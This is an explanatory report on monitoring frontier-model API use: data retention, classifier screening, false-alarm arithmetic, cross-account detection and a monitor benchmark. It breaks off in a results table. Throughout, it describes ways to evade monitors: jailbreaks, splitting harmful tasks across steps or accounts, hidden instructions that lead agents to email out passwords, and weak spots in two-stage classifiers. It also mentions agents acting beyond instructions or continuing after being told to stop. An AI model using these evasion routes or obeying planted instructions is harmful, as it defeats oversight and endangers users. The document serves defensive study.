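# Monitoring and auditing how frontier AI models are used through APIs: feasibility, cost and commercial incentives

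## What does a developer see when others use its model through an API?

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, sell access to them through APIs. OpenAI does this with its GPT models, Anthropic with Claude, and Google with Gemini. The customer's software sends text and receives the model's answer. The customer pays by the token, which Business Standard describes as a unit of text that can be a whole word or part of one.

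Up to four parties are involved when a model is used through an API. The developer trains the model and sells access to it. An integrator builds its own product on the API, such as a coding assistant or a help desk. The end user is the person or program that uses the product, and has no direct contact with the developer. Sometimes the integrator gets access through a cloud reseller, a cloud company that offers the model on its own platform, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Microsoft with Foundry.

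Some API use is harmful, and a developer trying to detect it must rely on the data that reaches its servers. A developer that sells access directly receives nearly everything about the text but very little about the person behind it. How much of this data it may keep is both a technical and a commercial question, and it became an open dispute in 2026, when Anthropic made 30 days of data storage a condition of using its strongest models.

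### One request, there and back

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells law offices a contract-review tool that runs on Claude. A paralegal pastes in a lease to find out which clauses favour the landlord.

The integrator has the paralegal's login, her office's subscription details and her network address. Its server then writes a new request containing standing instructions for the model (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, the lease, and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a search of a case-law database. The server sends all this under the integrator's API key, so the developer sees the integrator's account and payment details and the network address of the integrator's server. Nothing identifies the paralegal unless her name appears in the text. Anthropic requires some customers to route requests this way. According to its *API and data retention*,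 organisations on a no-storage contract cannot call the API directly from a web browser and must send requests from their own back end.

If the integrator buys directly from the developer, the developer now has the system prompt, the lease, the question, the answer as the model produces it, the token counts and the integrator's account. OpenAI classes account information, usage statistics and billing records as "system data", separate from "customer content", which covers the prompts and answers. Developers' promises not to store data apply to the content.

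When a model uses a tool that the integrator runs, the developer sees the model's call and whatever the integrator returns, but not what happens in between. To search the case-law database, for example, the model outputs a structured call, the integrator's server runs the search, and the result reaches the developer inside the next request. Some tools run on the developer's own machines, where the developer can see more. Anthropic keeps data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days.

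Once the answer goes back to the paralegal, the developer cannot see what she does with it. She may use it to advise a tenant, ignore it, or paste it into a forged letter. Similarly, a developer can read a script that tests a network for weak passwords but cannot tell whether the person who ran it owned the network.

What a developer sees changes when a cloud company resells its model, and it differs among the three big resellers. On Bedrock, which is run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the developer may see almost nothing. AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and under the terms in AWS's *Data protection* the developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers. An early June 2026 edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* did allow AWS to share classifier metrics with developers, which are scores from automatic systems that sort text into harmful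 and harmless. Broader sharing is technically possible, since in June 2026 customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). In the current edition of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS calls that setting a legacy one and states that it shares no content with developers.

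Foundry nearly reverses this arrangement. Microsoft says that Anthropic runs Claude there and is the data processor, while customers sign in through Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft also handles billing, according to documentation that Meyer (2026), a customer, quoted in a question on Microsoft's support site. Anthropic therefore has the text, while Microsoft knows who is paying. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic for review even when a customer picks the version of Claude hosted on Microsoft's own Azure cloud.

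Google sells Claude in two forms, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic, and the company that manages the service processes the data. The two companies give conflicting accounts of where retained data goes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that the data stays within the cloud provider's environment, while Google Cloud writes that customers must enable sharing of it with Anthropic. A customer who cares where the data goes would have to settle the question by contract.

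Developers have begun to offer integrators ways to identify end users, which partly makes up for developers not seeing those users directly. OpenAI lets an integrator attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code made by hashing (one-way scrambling) a user's email address or internal ID. OpenAI can then block one person and leave the rest of the product running. It recommends the identifier but does not require it, though it may suspend a whole organisation over suspicious cyber activity if the integrator has sent no identifiers. Integrators can also create profiles through Anthropic's *User Profiles*, which include a country, an account status and a hashed email address, among other details, but Anthropic does not verify any of them. Requests may also pass through other intermediaries. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that forwards requests to several developers,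 and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how an integrator can pass the codes through it.

### What developers look for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, focuses on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. Developers also have to consider more ordinary crimes and their own commercial interests. The cases below are illustrations, not reported incidents.

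- Help with biological attacks: a user wants a protocol that would make a pathogen spread more easily through the air. OpenAI currently restricts or blocks safety identifiers that show risky biology or chemistry activity.
- Help with cyberattacks: a user has the model write code to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its files.
- Fraud: one account produces thousands of messages from an invented bank official, each adapted to a different victim.
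- Stolen credentials: a thief finds an API key that a small firm left in published code, and runs his own traffic on the firm's account. The Forum mentions access from unexpected places and odd patterns of API calls as signs worth watching, and both would fit this case.
- Distillation campaigns: a rival company sends millions of ordinary questions through hundreds of accounts and trains its own model on the answers.
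- Agents that act beyond their instructions: an agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools. One that has the job of tidying a code library reads a hidden instruction in a file and emails out the passwords stored there. The person at the keyboard may be entirely innocent.

The evidence a developer needs depends on the kind of misuse. A single text is enough to identify a pathogen request. A distillation campaign may contain no objectionable text, only an implausible volume and range of questions, and the sign of a stolen key is a change in how the account is used. A fraudster's messages provide some evidence, but any one of them could be a real letter from a bank.

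### Four activities that go under the name of monitoring

Screening automatically checks each request and answer as it happens, and can block them. It needs the text being checked and sometimes the earlier conversation. It can also use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A very small classifier that reads these numbers is called a probe. Screening does not require storing anything after the answer is sent. OpenAI describes one version in which it delays the answer while it runs extra checks, and the user receives no text if a check fails. For GPT-5, it also sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

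Pattern monitoring is the automatic analysis of many requests together, across time and accounts. It requires records that can be linked, for example by account, payment method or end-user code. Anthropic argues for it in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Another is a state-backed espionage campaign, which Anthropic says its classifiers can detect only by analyzing many requests together. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can also review records of past traffic to learn what their real-time checks missed.

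Identity checks establish who a customer is before the developer grants access; banks call this "know your customer". The developer checks names, company records and stated purposes, and doesn't need to see any prompts. The Forum describes these checks mainly as a condition of access to versions of a model with weaker safeguards, for example for medical researchers who work on pathogens. It also recommends making it hard for one person to open many accounts. Identity checks don't cover the customer's own users, so in the lease example, a check on the software firm would reveal nothing about the paralegal.

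In an audit, someone other than the team responsible checks that the monitoring exists and works as claimed. The auditor needs data on how many requests the system flagged, what the reviewers then did, and how the system performed on test prompts whose harmfulness was already known. Anthropic says it keeps a tamper-proof log of every time a person accesses stored conversations. An auditor would want such a log, but keeping one doesn't count as an audit if only Anthropic reads it.

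Three measures describe the mistakes that screening and pattern monitoring make. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 90 of the harmful ones along with 1,000 harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests flagged, here 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests flagged, here about 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a system tuned to catch more harm also tends to refuse more harmless requests and slow the service down.

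### What developers keep, and for how long

Retention means storage of prompts and answers after the developer has served the request. It is a separate matter from training. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, yet by default it still stores that data for a while to look for abuse. The table gives the default terms for the main routes to a frontier model. The Bedrock rows follow the current European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and the Anthropic figures come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

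| Route | What the seller stores for abuse monitoring | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Logs that may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Anthropic's own API, most models | Prompts and answers | Deletion within 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic's own API, strongest models | All prompts and answers | 30 days, as a condition of access; longer for flagged content |
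| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Prompts that look suspicious to a classifier | Up to 90 days; customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, recent GPT models | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days |

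Anthropic's entry for most models is uncertain because the company describes its default in two conflicting ways. The help article used for the table says Anthropic deletes data within 30 days, while its technical documentation says conversation content is "not retained by default" except for the strongest models. The help article seems more accurate. Anthropic's settings page calls 30-day retention "standard", and when the company introduced the retention rule for its strongest models, it told customers without a no-storage contract that nothing would change for them, which makes sense only if it was already storing their data.

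Developers also store API data for reasons other than abuse monitoring. OpenAI's Responses API, one of the main ways to call its models, keeps responses for 30 days by default so that the customer's software can retrieve them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google caches inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, unless the customer turns caching off.

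Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the developer does not store prompts and answers after processing, with stated exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to apply for it. Under ZDR, OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material. It may also, after written notice, withdraw particular models from a customer's ZDR terms if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years even under ZDR, and says it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI says ZDR does not affect its logs of changes to users, API keys and settings.

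A developer can therefore still screen a ZDR customer's text as it passes through the developer's machines. It can also check who holds the account and count how often that account has set off a classifier. But it does not keep the text of requests that were not flagged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past language-model classifiers by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or by spreading it over several accounts, and under ordinary ZDR the developer has no record of those steps to review. OpenAI addresses this by running the pattern analysis on records in storage that the customer controls.

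## How well can harmful requests be caught one at a time?

Screening checks one exchange at a time, meaning one prompt and the model's answer to it. It needs no stored records, but it has to run on all traffic, so even a small cost per exchange adds up, and a low rate of mistaken refusals can still block many legitimate requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers all work at Anthropic, so the results below are a developer's tests of its own product. The system mainly targets jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. The researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of a list of forbidden questions.

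### From activations to a refusal

Anthropic bases its classifiers on a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. In its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. Claude writes large numbers of artificial prompts and answers, some allowed and some forbidden, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on these examples. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can amend the rules and generate new examples.

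The 2026 system has two parts, a probe and a larger classifier. As Claude processes each token, it computes a long list of activations at every layer of its network. The probe multiplies each activation (a) by a fixed weight (w), adds up the results and adds a constant (b), which gives the score z = w·a + b. A high score means the text resembles the harmful training examples. A standard formula turns z into a probability, with z = 0 corresponding to 50%.

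A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. Cunningham and colleagues used a 16-token window in training and used a running average in live use that gives the latest tokens the most weight.

They also had to train the probe with labels that mark a whole exchange as harmful, even though the probe scores every token, including the innocent opening lines of an exchange that turns harmful later. They therefore weighted each position in training by how strongly the probe's score there points to harm. A low score on innocent opening lines then adds almost no penalty, while a single confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a large one. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, averaging and weighting together worked better than either alone.

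When the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This classifier reads the prompt and answer together. The 2025 system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and it missed some harm visible only when the two are read together.

The system then combines the two scores:

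z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks an exchange whenever the final score is above zero, and the probe scores a chemistry student's question at 2. If the classifier scores it at −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the student gets her answer. If the classifier scores it at +1, the final score is 1.55, and the system blocks the exchange.

Including the probe's score in the combined score helps because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the attack data, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers did. The probe can also be oversensitive, since the system refuses an escalated exchange only if the combined score is too high. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

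### Attacks, refusals and computing cost since 2025

The 2025 system blocked most jailbreaks in testing but was expensive to run. When Anthropic tried 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. The share of conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. In a public challenge Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

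Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack, or "red-team", its 2026 system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and it did not succeed on all eight questions. The table compares the system with the three earlier designs.

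| Design | Computing cost (2025-style system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

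The robustness result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues also report that, during development, bugs in the surrounding software sometimes created vulnerabilities unrelated to the classifier's accuracy.

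The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from the small 2025 sample. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the improvement about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Refusals were already rare, and the big gain in 2026 was in cost.

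The researchers claim a 40-fold saving in computing compared with the single large classifier that reads every exchange in full, shown in the second row of the table (150 against 3.5, or about 43 times). That classifier used 50% more computing than the 2025-style system, so the saving over the 2025-style system is about 29-fold. Some of it comes from newer models and better-engineered software. The updated larger classifier, running alone, already used a third as much computing as its predecessor.

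Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This fits the other numbers, since 23.7% divided by 29 is about 0.8%. Opus was Anthropic's large model, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small one.

### Why probes are so cheap

A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the main model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

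An earlier Anthropic study with the same lead author, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), tested how much accuracy is lost by saving computation this way. The researchers trained several kinds of detector on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. They tested the detectors on harmless prompts and on about 6,500 harmful ones, including attacks that people had written against other classifiers. The best low-compute probes did better than a separate classifier that added about 2% to the computation, and worse than one that added about 9%. A classifier made by retraining only the last layer of the main model matched a separate classifier that added about 25%. Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so the compute figures for the probes and the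 retrained layer are illustrative.

The study calculates the cost of a two-stage system as the cost of the first stage plus the cost of the second multiplied by the share of harmless traffic that reaches it. Its illustrative costs are 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a large classifier. If 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier, as in the 2026 trial, the total is 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on everything.

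The researchers cautioned that nobody had yet attacked these probes directly, and the attackers in their data did not know the probes existed. A two-stage system also has a weak point, because the stronger classifier never examines anything that the first one clears. The red-teaming of the 2026 system partly addresses this concern, since it tested a probe against determined attackers.

Google now uses probes for cybersecurity in live versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt. It missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because one harmful passage hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest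 average missed about 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

The Google team then combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized general model instructed to classify prompts. The system uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Flash. Flash classified about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Probes did much worse on attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. The team's chosen probe missed 42% of those, and Flash missed 21%. The team concedes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

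### Tools on the open market

An integrator that wants its own screening cannot buy Anthropic's classifiers separately. It can buy or download general-purpose supervision tools, but these did badly in their first thorough independent test. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), a study from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tested five tools on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. It compared the tools with general models such as GPT-4, which were simply asked whether each prompt was harmful.

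One tool, LLM Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests about CBRN weapons or hacking. NeMo, made by the chip company NVIDIA, did much better but flagged about 19% of harmless prompts. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. No system caught more than 80% of harmful prompts in every category of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post on the results, reports that some tools had learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than its content, and flagged a jailbreak template even when it contained a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

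LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, another of the five, specialise in jailbreaks and similar attacks, which helps explain why they missed plain requests. The team defends testing them on such requests because a filter in a real product faces every kind of request, which is fair for an integrator who relies on one tool.

One reader objected under the post to the suggestion that developers should use a strong general model instead. The reader said that having a model monitor itself would roughly double the computing cost of a deployment, which was "not an expense worth paying at current margins". Kramár and colleagues give the same estimate for a monitor as capable as the model it monitors. The reader also suspected that the benchmark's harmless prompts were too obviously harmless to show how often a general model would refuse legitimate users. The CeSIA team proposed using a smaller model from the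 same family, for an overhead of perhaps 10%, but had not tested it. The two-stage systems at Anthropic and Google address the cost better because they run a general model only on the few exchanges where it is likely to matter.

The tools on the market have also improved. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor to the 2025 benchmark, compared 33 systems on detection, false alarms, speed and price. Specialised tools had caught up with general models on plainly worded requests, and typically ran about five times as fast. The best of them, Qwen3Guard, detected 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false alarms among 300 harmless ones. Specialised tools still lagged on jailbreaks. The median specialised tool flagged 50.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the median general model flagged 14.2%. Newer and larger general models mostly improved by raising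 fewer false alarms, and seldom caught more attacks.

Artificial test prompts can make a classifier look better than it is. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored a suspiciously high 97%, and the researchers realised that another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. When they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%.

Neither benchmark could test the developers' own systems, so these results give little evidence of how well those systems work. Anthropic's classifiers also have a narrower scope, CBRN content, while the benchmarks cover eleven kinds of harm, including hate speech and breaches of privacy. An integrator who buys a general tool should not expect it to match Anthropic's numbers.

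### A billion exchanges a day

Even a very accurate screen produces mostly false flags when harm is rare. Suppose a developer handles 1 billion exchanges a day, of which one in a million, or 1,000, are harmful. A screen that catches 90% of harmful exchanges flags 900 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, it adds about 500,000 false flags. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is therefore 900 out of 500,900, or about 0.2%.

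Suppose a second stage examines only the flagged exchanges, and keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 true flags and 500 false ones, so precision rises to about 62%. But the two stages together miss 190 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, up from 100 with the screen alone.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, sets out the arithmetic in odds, which makes it easier to follow. Each stage that flags an exchange multiplies the odds that the exchange is harmful by the stage's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate.

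- Before screening, the odds are about 1 to 1,000,000.
- The screen multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.0005 = 1,800, which gives about 1 to 556.
- The second stage multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which gives about 1.62 to 1, or 62%.

The volume, the share of harmful exchanges, the 90% detection rate and everything about the second stage are assumptions made for this example. The 0.05% false alarm rate comes from Anthropic's trial. It is actually the share of all traffic that the system flagged, but the two are nearly equal because harm is so rare that almost every flag is false. The rate was measured after both the probe and the larger classifier had run, so the example's "second stage" would be a further check on top of Anthropic's system, by a stronger model or a person. The rate also covers only CBRN content, and a developer that screens for fraud and cyberattacks as well will get false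 alarms from each.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the second stage's mistakes are independent of the screen's. A harmless exchange that the screen flags is probably unusual, such as a toxicologist's question about a nerve agent, and whatever triggered the screen may also trigger the second stage. If the second stage repeats the screen's mistake on just 1% of the false flags and otherwise performs as before, about 5,500 false flags survive instead of 500, and precision drops from 62% to about 13%. *Agentic Security* similarly argues that asking one model twice with different prompts adds delay and little else. Anthropic's finding that probes and ordinary classifiers make different mistakes is therefore valuable.

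Real two-stage systems cut false alarms, but nobody has shown that they reach the rate the example needs. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in legal contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 read every document and passed suspected cases to the stronger Opus 4.8. False alarms fell to 0.00% with no loss of detection, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for every document. But the example allows only one false alarm in 2 million harmless exchanges after both stages, and confirming a rate that low would take a test with millions of harmless documents.

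*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports a weaker result for a pair of models that checked the actions of AI agents. Adding the second model reduced the false alarm rate to 1.9%. When one case in a hundred was an attack, about 33% of flagged cases were real attacks. If one case in a million were an attack, the share would be about 0.005%.

The consequences of low precision depend on what the developer does with a flag. If it only blocks the answer, a false alarm rate of 0.05% means one harmless exchange in 2,000 fails, which most customers would probably tolerate. Suspending accounts or reporting people to the police on the same evidence would be indefensible, because more than 99% of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. Having staff read half a million flagged exchanges a day would be expensive, whatever the classifier costs to run.

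### When the same request can be harmless or harmful

Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. They are dual-use, meaning that the same answer serves a legitimate purpose for one person and a harmful one for another. Such requests are common in security work. A company's own tester and an attacker both want to know whether a piece of software has a weakness and whether it can be exploited, and the AI developer cannot tell from the request which of them is asking.

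Kramár and colleagues measured how much harder this makes screening. They tested their classifiers on ordinary coding prompts and on harmless security prompts that experts had selected because they looked like attacks. The security prompts included a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax had worked and requests to review code for weaknesses. The table shows four of the stronger classifiers. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, designed the last one, which is a probe.

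| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | False alarms on harmless security questions | Short attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| The team's chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% |

False alarms were roughly 10 to 50 times as common on security questions as on ordinary coding. Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed nearly twice as many attacks, so using a more capable model did not remove the trade-off between the two kinds of error. If security questions made up 1% of the billion daily exchanges, a false alarm rate of 6.7% would produce about 670,000 false alarms a day from those questions alone, compared with 500,000 in total in the earlier example.

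Some of this was deliberate, because the Google team set its thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. The team reasoned that ordinary users should almost never meet a refusal, but that an occasional refusal is acceptable for people whose questions resemble attacks. That is sensible for a general product, but it puts most of the inconvenience on security professionals, who are trying to prevent those attacks.

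Better training can reduce these errors only up to a point. If 99 defenders and one attacker send the same words, a classifier that reads only those words must give all 100 requests the same score, so it can only block all of them or none. Telling the attacker apart requires information from outside the exchange, such as who the customer is or what the account did last week.

*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an Anthropic classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application. According to the report, the project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily and evade immunity, and the user had ties to a military research institute. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude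 for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic never established whether the researchers it blocked meant any harm. It closed the accounts because they combined sensitive work with efforts to hide where the users were and what they were doing. The classifier had found a request worth investigating, but the evidence for closing the accounts came largely from how the users behaved.

Leong reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, reject all dual-use biology questions. This means Anthropic doesn't have to guess at intent, but the safeguards refuse vaccine researchers who ask such questions as well as people planning attacks.

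## What does it take to catch misuse spread over many requests and accounts?

Suppose a user asks about publicly known weaknesses in the software a certain firm runs. A few days later, the same account asks how the firm's staff connect to their office network from home, and then how remote-access tools work on that network. System administrators ask all of these questions, but together they look like preparation for a break-in when they concern one company and come from someone with no connection to it. A screen that checks one exchange at a time will miss this pattern, however accurate it is, because no single exchange contains the evidence.

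OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists other risks of this sort, including people repeatedly probing a model's safeguards, coordinating across accounts, or disguising a threat as routine research. The user may also be innocent, as when an agent continues a task after its user has told it to stop.

Weak signs of misuse add up quickly. Suppose each of seven requests is three times as common among attackers as among other users, and one user in a million is an attacker. One such request raises the odds to about 3 in a million, far too low to act on. All seven multiply the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187, to about 1 to 457, which justifies a closer look but doesn't prove misuse. As with two-stage screening, though, the calculation assumes the signs are independent, and a hired security tester would make all seven requests too.

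### From stored traffic to a case

To find patterns across requests and accounts, a developer needs a record of them. It can store prompts and answers in full, or something smaller, such as summaries, classifier scores or lists of the tools an agent called. Storing full text exposes more of a customer's business, but it lets the developer search old traffic for things it wasn't looking for at the time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Stored classifier scores would have helped only if someone had decided beforehand to score for this kind of research.

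The developer then has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes in unusual detail how this is done. Accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata (technical information sent with each request), and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In another campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

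Linking accounts matters because each one may look unremarkable. Anthropic found that in one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. A per-account volume limit strict enough to stop this would also stop many ordinary customers.

Linking accounts can also group unrelated users together or miss connections between related ones. Employees of one firm share a network address and a company card, but so do unrelated customers of a reseller. Anthropic found one account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the accounts it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three used the same proxy services, which forward requests and hide their origin. A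 shared network is therefore good evidence that accounts have the same supplier, but weaker evidence that their users have the same purpose.

Once requests are linked, a monitor can read them in order and score the sequence. Counting suspicious steps is a poor way to score it. In a study drawing on 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic singled out one attack that differed from those of less dangerous actors in how an AI agent coordinated the techniques, not in the number of techniques.

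Scoring works for patterns that someone has already described. To find others, developers can group similar activity and examine the groups. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, introduced a way to do this without people reading individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model labels each group, and the system discards groups too small to keep the people in them anonymous. An analyst sees the labels and group sizes.

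In one early use, Clio's groups revealed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam from similar prompts, although the individual conversations did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic, but excluded certain customers, including organisations with ZDR agreements. In 2025 Anthropic described a related method for agents that operate a computer, in which a model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. This can expose a click farm, where each click on an advertisement is innocent on its own. Because groups must reach a minimum size, clustering of this kind misses a careful attacker who acts alone.

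The last step is to open a case, which a person usually reviews, though what that person can see varies. At Anthropic, a few approved reviewers can read flagged conversations that the company has retained. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system in which the monitor writes a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's own security team investigates.

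### A test of monitors that read in sequence

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, 2026) measures how much better a monitor detects misuse when it reads more than one message. The benchmark contains about 6,200 traces, which are records of an AI agent working with a user and a set of tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look harmless alone. In others, a tool returns text with a hidden instruction and the agent obeys it. The benchmark also has harmless traces for comparison, traces with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and traces in which the agent refuses.

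The researchers also asked whether alarms come at a useful time. In one 72-message trace, the agent drafts a fake email from a company's IT department, starts to send it to staff at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The first alarm counts as timely if it comes between those two points, because the agent has done nothing clearly harmful before message 25 and the data is gone after message 68.

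Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, all running on Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google. Their thresholds are set to flag at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor does | Split-up tasks detected | First alarm timely | Hidden instructions detected | First alarm timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
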